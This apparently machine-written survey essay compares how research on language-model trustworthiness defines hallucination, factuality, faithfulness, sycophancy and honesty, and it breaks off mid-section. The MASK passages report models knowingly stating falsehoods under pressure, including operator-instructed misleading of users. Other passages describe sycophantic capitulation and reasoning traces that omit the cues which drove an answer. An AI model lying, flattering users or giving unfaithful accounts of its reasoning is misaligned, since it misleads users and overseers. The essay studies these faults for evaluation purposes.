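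Sun and colleagues report that less sycophantic models are better at correcting false premises, but their figures hardly support this. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between resisting sycophancy and correcting false premises is about 0.14 for the persona test and 0.03 for the preference test, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Llama2-7b changed its opinion to suit the user more often than any other model, yet it corrected 71.8% of the false premises.

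### Where other surveys put the two axes

*DecodingTrust* (2023), which focuses on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, has no truthfulness dimension. Its eight perspectives are toxicity, stereotype bias, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. A model that invents dates would not necessarily do badly on any of them. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks, but it was easier to manipulate with prompts written to get around its safeguards, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely. Huang and colleagues' two-axis taxonomy treats following instructions as part of faithfulness, so a model that is more faithful in that sense may also be easier to manipulate.

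*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrustGen, a newer benchmark that shares some authors with TrustLLM. (This Huang is not the author of the two-axis taxonomy.) TrustGen generates fresh test cases because new models appear faster than anyone can organise large fixed evaluations. One component collects source material, a second turns it into test cases, and a third varies the wording. For language models, TrustGen divides truthfulness into hallucination, sycophancy and honesty. Most of the models the team tested, which date from early 2025 or before, scored fairly well overall, and some open-source models matched or beat the leading proprietary ones. The team warns that a high score doesn't make a model reliable in every context.

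*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Its five dimensions are truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy.

| Survey | Dimensions | Factuality | Faithfulness to the input | No heading for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7 | Reliability, mainly as misinformation | Reliability, as hallucination | Honesty, following instructions |
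| *DecodingTrust* | 8 | None | None | Truthfulness of any kind |
| Sun and colleagues | 8, of which 6 tested | Truthfulness, in several tests | Truthfulness, in several tests | Honesty, calibration |
| Huang, Gao and colleagues | 7 for language models | Truthfulness, as hallucination | No separate heading | Calibration |
| *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* | 9 | Hallucination | Hallucination | Truthfulness, honesty, sycophancy |
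| Wang and colleagues | 5 | Truthfulness, as hallucination | Truthfulness, as hallucination | Honesty, sycophancy |

The surveys agree much more on fairness, privacy and robustness than on how to divide up false output, so a "truthfulness" score from one can't replace a "reliability" score from another, even for the same model. The scores also go out of date quickly. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, describes DecodingTrust and TrustLLM as snapshots in time.

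### Faults that fit neither axis

The best argument for treating truthfulness as one dimension of trustworthiness is that some faults damage trust without making any single statement false or unfaithful. Suppose a model tells one user that practical gifts are best and another that symbolic gifts are best, in each case because the user said so first. Neither opinion is false or conflicts with the prompt. Someone would have to compare the two conversations to see the fault, so a checker that marks one reply at a time will miss it.

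Miscalibration similarly cannot be seen in a single answer, because calibration is a property of many answers taken together. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Liu and colleagues also show that the confidence a model states can differ from the probability it assigns internally. In their example, a model wrote that it was 80% confident in its answer but assigned that answer an internal probability of 0.99. A user who saw only the text could not know this.

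*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates dishonesty from inaccuracy. A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. It lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to believe the statement. "Belief" here means only the answer that the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise.

Suppose two models each write a press release that says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931. The first does so because the client wants an earlier anniversary, and it gives the correct year, 1932, whenever someone asks neutrally. The second gives 1931 however anyone asks. A fact-checker would mark the two press releases identically. Under the definitions above, the first model is accurate but dishonest, while the second is honest but inaccurate and is the only one that better information would help.

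MASK tests this with 1,500 examples written by people. Each has a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, and neutral questions about the same fact. The procedure is:

1. The model answers the pressure prompt.
2. In separate queries, it answers neutral questions about the fact three times, plus two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter.
3. An LLM judge extracts the position taken in each reply.
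4. A program compares the statement with the belief, and the belief with the truth.

If the model's neutral answers are inconsistent, it counts as having no belief on that point and so can't lie about it. The team also avoided prompts that offer "new evidence", since these might change the model's belief instead of testing whether the model departs from it.

Ren and colleagues reported that Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the lowest rate of the ten models they listed. These models are now old, but the finding about scale is more lasting. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.873) but less honest (−0.599). This shows that an accuracy test can't double as an honesty test, though it doesn't prove that scale causes lying. Ren and colleagues think that design choices and later training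 explain much of the difference in honesty.

The benchmark's examples assume an intention to mislead, but its procedure doesn't check for one. When the team labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic results agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time, so small gaps between models mean little. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so a model can score well by dodging the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 points of that score must come from evasions, refusals and missing beliefs.

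The two-axis taxonomy also gives contradictory labels to some responses to the pressure prompts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt in MASK. In one, the operator privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. A model that complies follows its instructions but contradicts the facts it was given, so it is both faithful and unfaithful to its input. Neither label shows that the model has misled the user, which is the main problem.

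MASK also suggests a way to separate two kinds of sycophancy. When ChatGPT dropped 105 in favour of 150, the user may have persuaded it, or it may have given in while still "believing" 105. Asking the question again in a new, neutral conversation would show whether ChatGPT already reliably knew the answer, but it wouldn't fully settle which of the two happened, because the user's objection would be missing.

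### What a single score hides

A single score for a broad heading can hide large differences between models. TrustLLM ranks GPT-4 third for hallucination and ERNIE fourth, with averages of 0.516 and 0.515 over four tests. GPT-4 had the best result on two of those tests and the worst on the other two, while ERNIE scored between 0.43 and 0.66 on all four. Someone choosing a model to check summaries could not tell from the averages that GPT-4 is much better at it (0.760 against 0.460).

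A single score also doesn't show why a model fails. ChatGPT had already got the sum right before it agreed to 150, so more information wouldn't have helped. Liu and colleagues trace sycophancy partly to training that rewards models for agreeing with people, and propose changing how that training balances agreement against other values. A single score also hides trade-offs, such as the opposite trends in accuracy and honesty that Ren and colleagues found.

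Supporters of broad surveys can fairly answer that a benchmark for factuality alone would miss such trade-offs. Huang, Gao and colleagues report that improving one dimension of trustworthiness often affects others. Sun and colleagues also publish the separate results behind their rankings, so readers can see GPT-4's odd pattern. The objection therefore applies to the combined score. A long list of faults is still a good checklist if evaluators report each fault separately.

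### The other meaning of "faithfulness"

Wang and colleagues put hallucination and faithfulness under truthfulness. They use faithfulness in a different sense from the one used so far, to mean that a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. They point out that researchers often confuse this with faithfulness to the input, and cite the definition in the two-axis taxonomy as an example of the latter. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* uses both senses. It covers faithfulness to the input under hallucination, and has a separate section under explainability on evaluating the other kind.

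The issue arises with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. These steps are also generated text, and they may not give the real reason for the answer, even though they look like a record of how the model reached it.

Researchers can't directly read how a model reaches its answer, so they change the prompt and see how the output changes. Turpin and colleagues added a line in which the user suggests an answer. Models often switched to that answer, but their written reasoning typically didn't mention the suggestion. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted cues such as a professor's opinion and counted how often models that changed their answer acknowledged the cue. Wang and colleagues report that models trained to reason did better than others on such tests but still failed to mention some cues.

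In another experiment, Lanham and colleagues (2023) measured whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning short at different points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how often the answer matched the one it gave after its full reasoning. The score is the area above the curve that plots this match rate against the share of reasoning kept. For example, if the answers match 40% of the time with no reasoning, 60% with half of it and 100% with all of it, joining these points with straight lines leaves an area of 0.35 above the curve. If the answers always matched, the area would be 0, which would suggest that the answer was already fixed before the model wrote any steps.

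In Lanham and colleagues' results, this score ranged from under 10% on some tasks to over 60% on others. A low score is ambiguous because a capable model may not need the steps for an easy question, even if they describe its method accurately. A model that tends to choose option A will also give the same answer at every cut. Bentham and colleagues proposed a correction for this tendency, based on how often a model's answer stays the same when the tester shuffles the options.

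Some researchers judge faithfulness from the text alone, without an intervention. Xu and colleagues call a response faithful when the answer and the reasoning are both correct, unfaithful when only the answer is correct, and false when the answer is wrong. Under that rule, a response that accurately reports a mistake in the model's reasoning can never be classed as faithful. The rule therefore tests correctness, which is a matter of factuality rather than faithfulness.

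Faithfulness to a source and faithfulness of the stated reasoning need separate scores because a response can have either without the other. Suppose a user attaches an article that gives 1932 as a bridge's opening year, and adds that she thinks the answer is 1932. If the model answers "1932" because she suggested it, but writes that it relied on the article, the answer is faithful to the article but the reasoning is unfaithful. If the article gives 1931 instead, and the model writes "The article gives 1931, but I am going by what I remember, which is 1932", the answer departs from the article, but the reasoning may accurately describe how the model reached it.

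Factual accuracy and the faithfulness of stated reasoning can also move in opposite directions across models. Wang and colleagues, whose survey covers papers up to June 2025, cite studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on factual questions, and others in which their stated reasoning was more faithful. A bank that uses a model to summarise loan applications needs to know whether the summaries match the forms, but a high score on that measure wouldn't show a refused applicant whether the reason in her letter is the real one, which is what she needs to know.

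## The view that factual error is not hallucination

The two-axis taxonomy treats a false statement about the world as one kind of hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They define hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Whether the output is true is a matter of factuality, which they think needs its own benchmarks and remedies.

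Their main argument is that factuality and hallucination are checked against different references. An evaluator checking whether a statement is true needs an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about which authority to trust. Checking for hallucination in principle requires only the text the model received, in training or in the prompt. A controversial claim is therefore not a hallucination if something in the training data supports it. The same applies to a popular myth that the model learned from the web, which is why Bang and colleagues class TruthfulQA as a test of factuality.

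People who hold this view also argue that hallucination and factual error need different fixes. A developer can train a model to abstain (decline to answer) when it is uncertain, which reduces hallucination but teaches the model no new facts. Retrieving documents and adding them to the prompt supplies facts the model lacks.

### The Olympics example

Suppose someone asks a model in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model's training data end in September 2023, and it answers Tokyo in 2021. The answer is false, because Paris held the Games in 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination. They would count an answer that named Cape Town, which has never held the Games.

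In another case, the user attaches a document saying the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model replies "Paris". This is true, but Bang and colleagues count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Faithfulness to the source would give the same verdict on Mars. The Tokyo verdict is new, but it holds only if the reply describes the world as it was when the training data ended in September 2023. "Latest" refers to the time of the question, December 2024. The data support the claim that Tokyo was the latest host in September 2023, but not that it still was in December 2024, and they would have included many articles about the Games due in Paris the following summer. If the reply is about December 2024, the model has no support for it, and it is a hallucination. A model that wrote "as of September 2023" would make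 the date clear, and its answer would also be true.

### Earlier work on the distinction

Bang and colleagues cite two earlier works for the claim that hallucination and factuality are distinct problems, but one of them, *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), doesn't support it. The paper discusses what chatbots mean for fact-checkers and the public. It uses "hallucinations" to mean factually false statements and lists two types, one unfaithful to the input and the other incorrect about the world. Bang and colleagues reject this two-axis scheme. The abstract of the 2024 version, *Factuality challenges in the era of large language models and opportunities for fact-checking*, still describes false content as "commonly referred to as hallucinations".

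The disagreement extends to outdated answers. A table in the slides of a talk by Augenstein (2024), *Detecting Factual Errors of Large Language Models*, lists hallucinations among the problems that outdated knowledge causes, so the Tokyo answer would presumably count as a hallucination. Augenstein and colleagues do support a different part of the argument. They write that accurate reference data for judging factuality are costly to maintain and go out of date, which is a good reason to want a test that doesn't need such data.

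The better precedent is *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, which Cunxiang Wang and colleagues posted in 2023 and later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*. Yuxia Wang, Minghan Wang and colleagues (2024) report its definitions in their own survey, *Factuality of Large Language Models*. The earlier survey defines factuality as a model's ability to produce factual content that agrees with reliable sources such as dictionaries, Wikipedia or textbooks. This covers common sense and specialist knowledge as well as general facts. The survey distinguishes factual errors, which involve inaccurate information, from hallucinations, which may be unexpected but true.

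Yuxia Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define factuality as the ability to generate content consistent with facts and world knowledge, and describe hallucination as "baseless or untruthful content, not grounded in the given source". The word "untruthful" means that factual errors can still count as hallucinations. They also say that a factually correct reply can be a hallucination if it is off topic or more detailed than the user requested. That seems too broad, since any accurate but long-winded answer would count as a hallucination.

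Like Bang and colleagues, both surveys separate hallucination from factuality. But Bang and colleagues' argument depends on defining hallucination relative to the training data, and neither survey defines it that way.

Yuxia Wang and colleagues also indicate how hard it is to check facts automatically. They sort test sets by the kind of answer required: free text, yes or no, a short answer or list, or multiple choice. Free text is the most realistic and the hardest to mark. Programs usually split it into claims and look up evidence for each one. In one 2023 test they report, a leading checker that used GPT-4 and Google Search scored only 0.63 out of 1 at identifying false claims. The score combines how many false claims the checker finds with how often it is right when it flags one. Newer checkers may do better.

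### Input, context and fact

Bang and colleagues direct their objection at two surveys, the one by Huang and colleagues and *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, which Zhang and colleagues posted in 2023. Zhang and colleagues divide hallucinations into three kinds, according to what the output conflicts with:

- **Input-conflicting** output departs from the user's request or from material that the user supplied.
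- **Context-conflicting** output contradicts what the model wrote earlier. *Drowzee* (2024), a method for testing models, gives the example of a model that confuses two people during a conversation about one topic.
- **Fact-conflicting** output contradicts established knowledge about the world.

Self-contradiction has its own category here, as it does in the scheme Li and colleagues credit to Banerjee and colleagues. *OnionEval* (2025), a benchmark for smaller models, credits the three categories to Zhang and colleagues.

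Later papers have changed the definitions. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) defines context-conflicting output as output that contradicts information *from the user*, which is hard to distinguish from input-conflicting output. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) uses a language model to sort errors into the three kinds. Its prompt describes input-conflicting output as differing from the source, but adds in brackets that "the model does not answer the question". A summary that misreports its article fits the main description but not the bracketed addition.

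Bang and colleagues correctly object that both surveys confuse hallucination with factuality and have no category for inconsistency with the training data. The Tokyo and Cape Town answers get the same label under either scheme, although the first is out of date and the second is invented.

How much this distinction matters depends on how the label is used. Someone planning a trip needs to know only that both answers are wrong, but a developer needs to know why, because newer data would correct the Tokyo answer but might not reduce the tendency to invent hosts. Huang and colleagues could reply that they treat flawed data as a *cause* of hallucination, so a developer can record the cause next to the category. But benchmarks usually report only the category, and a single rate for factual errors would combine both kinds of error.

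### How "extrinsic" changed its meaning

Bang and colleagues say they keep the original division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination while redefining it for language models. Three of them (Bang, Ji and Pascale Fung) also worked on the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues. The redefinition changes the original division more than their description suggests.

Ji and colleagues call a claim extrinsic if the source text neither supports nor contradicts it. Bang and colleagues keep that condition and also require that the claim not be consistent with the training data. When the training data contradicts itself, they don't count content as a hallucination if any part of the data supports it, so "consistent" here means supported by at least some of the data. They also widen "intrinsic" from claims that contradict the input to include claims that the input doesn't support.

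The summary of the London mayoral race correctly added the year, 2016, although the article didn't give it. This was an extrinsic hallucination in the original sense. Under the new definitions it is intrinsic, because the article doesn't support it, and not extrinsic, because the training data of any recent model would surely contain the year of that election.

The new categories also overlap. The same summary invented an MP called Zac Goldwin. The article doesn't support this, so the error is intrinsic. But the article doesn't rule him out either, and presumably nothing in the training data supports him, so the error also meets the definition of extrinsic. In practice the benchmark avoids the overlap by testing for intrinsic hallucination only when the model has a source text, and for extrinsic hallucination only when it doesn't.

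The table applies the four sets of definitions to the same outputs. The column for Ji and colleagues uses their original definitions, under which a question with no accompanying text supports almost nothing in the answer.

| Output | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source; gives Tokyo as the latest host, from old data | extrinsic | factuality | fact-conflicting | not a hallucination |
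| No source; gives Cape Town as the latest host | extrinsic | factuality | fact-conflicting | extrinsic |
| Document says Mars; model answers Paris | intrinsic | faithfulness | input-conflicting | intrinsic |
| Summary adds a true year that the article lacks | extrinsic | faithfulness | unclear, as nothing conflicts | intrinsic |
| Note wrongly says 1931; model repeats it | not a hallucination | factuality | fact-conflicting | not a hallucination |
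| No source; gives a bridge eight lanes, then six | extrinsic | faithfulness | context-conflicting | no category of its own |

No two columns agree in every row. An "extrinsic hallucination rate" from before 2025 measures something different from one in HalluLens, even though HalluLens cites the earlier paper for the term.

### The three new tasks

Bang and colleagues argue that no existing benchmark properly measures extrinsic hallucination in their sense, so they built three tasks to measure it. Software generates new questions for each evaluation, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

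**PreciseWikiQA** contains 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951. The questions come from ten groups of pages, ranked by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links, which roughly indicates how often its subject appears in training data. A language model writes each question and answer from a section of the page, and Llama-3.1-70B marks the replies. In a check of some of the generated answers, 97.2% were correct.

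The task has three measures. The false refusal rate, *r*, is the share of questions that the model declines to answer, which counts as a fault because the answers should be in its training data. The hallucination rate, *h*, is the share of wrong answers *among the questions it attempts*. The correct answer rate is the share of all questions that it gets right, so:

correct = (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)

The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is (1 − *r*)*h*. The paper's results table omits this figure, but it is useful for comparing a model that often declines to answer with one that rarely does.

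**LongWiki** has 250 prompts that need a reply of at least a paragraph. Software splits each reply into claims and looks for support in Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall@32 is the number of supported claims divided by 32, so that a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence. If a reply makes 40 claims and 24 are supported, its precision is 0.60 and its recall is 0.75. The final score, F1@32, is the harmonic mean of the two, here about 0.67.

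NonExistentRefusal tests how models answer questions about things that don't exist. One part has 8,000 names made by mixing the words in real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. The other has 1,950 businesses, events and products generated by language models, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The mixed names were checked against databases and the generated ones with a search engine. The false acceptance rate is the share of replies in which the model treats the thing as real.

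Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the results for five of them as percentages. The "wrong overall" column is calculated using the formula above.

| Model | Refused (PreciseWikiQA) | Wrong when attempted | Wrong overall | F1@32 (LongWiki) | Accepted non-existent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 43.3 | 75.8 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 11.6 | 62.0 | 6.9 |
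| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.2 | 51.0 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 24.4 | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1 | 75.5 | 74.7 | 47.8 | 83.5 |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers of any model on PreciseWikiQA (52.6%), but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as Llama-3.1-405B, which refused more than half of the questions. Which of the two is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The smallest Llama model gave the fewest wrong answers of the five, but only because it attempted few questions. When it answered, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-4o.

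Refusals also complicate the results for questions about things that don't exist. The Gemma models refused every question about invented medicines, but they refuse to discuss real ones too, so this doesn't show that they can tell the two apart. A Claude model described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then said it couldn't add anything more with confidence. The description is still made up, but the caveat gives a reader some warning.

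All 13 models did worse on the mixed names than on the made-up businesses, events and products. This result is reversed at one point in the paper's text, but the results table is clear. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the mixed names and 18.7% of the others. This may be because a mixed Latin name looks just like thousands of real ones.

The judge is a Llama model, as are four of the tested models, and most of the team worked at Meta, which makes Llama. The judge agreed with people about 95% of the time on this task, so bias toward Llama models probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 6.9% and 42.3%, though it could affect smaller gaps.

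Bang and colleagues use three existing benchmarks for intrinsic hallucination. One tests summaries, one tests answers based on accurate documents, and one tests answers based on documents that are contradictory, false or missing the answer. By December 2024 many leading models had hallucination rates below 5% on the summaries, and GPT-4o's rate was 1.5%. Models did much worse on false documents because they often answered from common knowledge instead, as in the Mars example.

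### Wikipedia as a substitute for the training data

The definition refers to a model's training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Bang and colleagues therefore assume that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, and they check the answers against it. The assumption is reasonable, but it means that two of the three tasks rely on an external authority, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

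Suppose a forum post in the training data says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931, and a model repeats this. Under the definition, the answer isn't a hallucination, because part of the training data supports it. PreciseWikiQA would count it as one, because Wikipedia says 1932. LongWiki has a similar problem with true claims. If a model takes a detail from a book in the training data and Wikipedia doesn't mention it, LongWiki counts the detail as unsupported.

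NonExistentRefusal needs weaker assumptions. The training data probably don't describe an invented species, so nearly everything a model generates about its habitat lacks support. But nearly all of it will also be false, so the same replies would fail a factuality test. Showing whether the distinction makes a difference would require answers like Tokyo, which are false but agree with the training data, and none of the three new tasks is designed to identify them.

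The paper's comparison with SimpleQA, a set of short questions for testing factuality, also suggests that the same test can measure factuality or hallucination, depending on what one assumes about the training data. SimpleQA reports the share of attempted answers that are correct, and subtracting this from 100% gives the hallucination rate as defined in PreciseWikiQA. About 80% of SimpleQA's questions draw on Wikipedia, and it ranks models in a similar order to PreciseWikiQA. Bang and colleagues accept that SimpleQA could stand in for a test of extrinsic hallucination if evaluators read its scores as hallucination rates.

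The two approaches still differ in practice. Bang and colleagues exclude benchmarks that use live web searches or very recent events, since a model can't have learned about events after its training. They also insist on counting refusals, which many factuality benchmarks leave out. An evaluator could adopt both practices without accepting the new definition.

A developer with access to the training data could apply the definition more directly, but it would still be difficult. Bang and colleagues point out that the supporting text could be anywhere in the data, which Yuxia Wang and colleagues say typically runs to trillions of tokens. The developer would also have to decide what counts as support. The product of two seven-digit numbers may appear nowhere in the data, but a correct answer is hardly a hallucination, so support has to include what follows from the data. Van Deemter's objection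 then applies, because in classical logic every claim follows from contradictory data. Requiring support from a single consistent part of the data avoids this problem, but then a false claim would not count as a hallucination if even one web page in the data made the same mistake.

The definition is therefore more useful for explaining an error than for scoring it. A developer can use it to ask whether the model learned the mistake or made it up, which may be answerable even when nobody can calculate a hallucination rate. Factuality remains the better measure for users, who mostly want to know whether the answer is true.

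### How a later taxonomy describes HalluLens

The older usage has continued alongside the new one. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) review methods of fact-checking language models in *Hallucination to Truth*, using hallucination in the title as the opposite of truth. Cossio adopts the new definition of extrinsic hallucination but also keeps factual error as a type of hallucination, a combination that Bang and colleagues argue against.

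Cossio also misdescribes the benchmark. He says HalluLens sorts hallucinations into factual, ethical, logical, temporal and task-specific kinds, and labels each example with its category, its severity and whether it has support. Bang and colleagues' taxonomy has only two categories, extrinsic and intrinsic, and deliberately excludes factual error. They measure rates of refusal, error, support and false acceptance, but do not score severity. Someone who chose HalluLens from Cossio's description to find ethically harmful output would have chosen the wrong test, so a survey's account of a benchmark is worth checking against the original paper.

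His entry on FActScore makes a similar mistake. He presents it as a test of whether summaries follow from their source documents, which would make it a measure of faithfulness. Yuxia Wang et al. and Bang et al. both describe it as a test of generated biographies. It checks the biographies' claims against Wikipedia, so it measures factuality.

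## The view that errors should be sorted by what the model knows and admits

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by asking the model the same question in different words, which outsiders can do even though they can rarely search its training data. It defines a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, where "confident" means only that the model expresses no doubt. The error is a *semantic illusion* if some equivalent prompt gets the right answer, and a *confabulation* if none does. "I don't know" and "I'm not sure, but maybe 1931" belong to a separate class, expressed uncertainty, which the paper doesn't count as hallucination.

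They separate out uncertainty because readers can tell from a hedge that they should check the answer, but not from a bare "1931". They divide confident errors into two kinds because they expect each to need a different fix. Rewording the prompt may be enough to fix a semantic illusion, but correcting a confabulation probably requires information that the model lacks.

The terms "semantic illusion" and "confabulation" both come from the study of people. In one semantic illusion, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Clinicians use "confabulation" for false stories that patients with memory loss tell to fill a gap, without meaning to deceive.

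### The label rule

The evaluator starts with an original prompt and prepares a set of variants. These can be paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions (such as "output only the answer"), or different settings for how the model picks its words. The question then gets the first label that fits:

1. **Not a hallucination**, if the reply to the original prompt is right.
2. **Semantic illusion**, if the reply to at least one variant is right.
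3. **Expressed uncertainty**, if no reply is right but at least one expresses doubt.
4. **Confabulation**, if every reply is wrong and none expresses doubt.

An evaluator might ask a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened (1932), rephrase the question twice, and then add the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know". The table shows five possible outcomes.

| Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | "I don't know" allowed | Label |
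|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 | not a hallucination |
| 1931 | 1931 | 1932 | 1931 | semantic illusion |
| 1931 | 1930 | 1931 | 1931 | confabulation |
| 1931 | 1930 | 1931 | I don't know | expressed uncertainty |
| I don't know | 1931 | 1932 | I don't know | semantic illusion |

The last two rows conflict with the definition. In the fourth, the model gave a confident wrong answer to the original question, but the rule doesn't count it as a hallucination because the model expressed doubt in reply to a different prompt. In the fifth, the model declined to answer the original question, but the rule counts this as a hallucination. These conflicts arise because the definition applies to a single answer, while the rule labels the question as a whole. An evaluator could fix this by checking the original reply for doubt first, and using the variants only to classify the confident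 errors.

### How many prompts are enough

Kim and colleagues tried 30 paraphrases of each question and recommend using about ten, because labels based on that many agreed well with labels based on all 30 (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.8 out of 1). More prompts can only remove questions from the confabulation class, so the researchers treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible.

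But a label can be stable and still misdescribe what the model knows. A model might have learned only that the bridge opened in the 1930s, and pick a year from that decade at random each time. Each try has a one in ten chance of being right, so the chance of at least one right answer in *n* tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 65% for ten tries and 96% for thirty. The rule would probably label the question a semantic illusion, which implies that the model could reach the right year, when it was only guessing.

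The illusions in the experiment look a little like this. For the typical illusion, one model answered correctly on only 17% of the variants and the other on 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases made the right answer no more likely on average, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. Guessing a name is much harder than guessing a year within a decade, so luck probably explains only some of the illusions. Requiring a right answer on, say, a third of the variants would exclude most lucky guesses.

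The rule can also miss knowledge that the model has. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists, given a description with one decisive fact. A physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", for example, can't be Einstein, but a model may still choose him because the theory's name is strongly associated with him. Across eight model set-ups and 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of these errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts. If every paraphrase triggered the same association, Kim and colleagues' rule would label the error a confabulation, suggesting that the model lacked the knowledge. The separate questions wouldn't change the label, because they aren't paraphrases of the original.

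### What researchers count as hallucination

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the papers by definition:

| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 19 | 21% |
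| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

They then surveyed 24 first authors of such papers before showing them the new taxonomy. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. In the audit, 15% of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of those had not tested whether rewording the question would remove the error.

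The audit's four categories are rather coarse. It puts HalluLens under "any factual error", which Bang and colleagues exclude from hallucination, but no other category fits better because none covers the training data.

### The re-test of 14 methods

To see whether the classes matter in practice, Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and short factual questions with no documents attached. They labelled the errors twice, once using only instructions that asked for an answer and once adding the instruction that invites "I don't know". They gave the methods only the original questions.

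The first two rows of the table show how the errors divided between the classes. The other rows are averages over the seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. All figures are percentages.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36 | 62 | 2 |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4 | 64 | 32 |
| Errors missed, no invitation | 34.2 | 35.6 | 22.9 |
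| Errors missed, with invitation | 50.4 | 35.9 | 30.8 |
| Flagged errors corrected, no invitation | 3.9 | 29.5 | 0.0 |
| Flagged errors corrected, with invitation | 2.2 | 30.4 | 0.4 |

The clearest result is in the last two rows. The methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but at most 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues predicted both results.

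Some of that gap may follow from the definition. A semantic illusion is a question that the model sometimes gets right, so almost anything that disturbs its output might produce the right answer. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the variants and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. This shows that the methods didn't copy the labelling procedure, but a method that only changes how the model picks its words could still benefit from the definition.

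The evidence on detection is weaker. Detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained after the invitation and 36% of the illusions, but the standard deviation across methods was about 25 to 34 percentage points. With only seven methods, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that these detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination. Without the invitation, the detectors' average hallucination scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for illusions. The order was similar with the invitation. Kim and colleagues count a high score for expressed uncertainty as a failure because they don't regard such uncertainty as hallucination.

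The flaw in the label rule undermines this conclusion. The invitation moved most of the confabulations into the uncertainty class, but the detectors were still run on replies to the original questions. Many of those replies were presumably confident and wrong, so it was correct to flag them. Without the invitation, this problem is smaller, but only 2% of the errors are in the uncertainty class, so the comparison depends on very few questions.

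### Consistency as a second axis

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, also vary the prompt, but they avoid claims about what a model knows. They start from the fact that a model's accuracy can barely change between prompts while many of its individual answers do, which they call *prompt multiplicity*. They measure it in two ways:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of questions in a benchmark on which at least two prompts lead to different answers.
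- **Self-consistency** is the probability, for one question, that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer.

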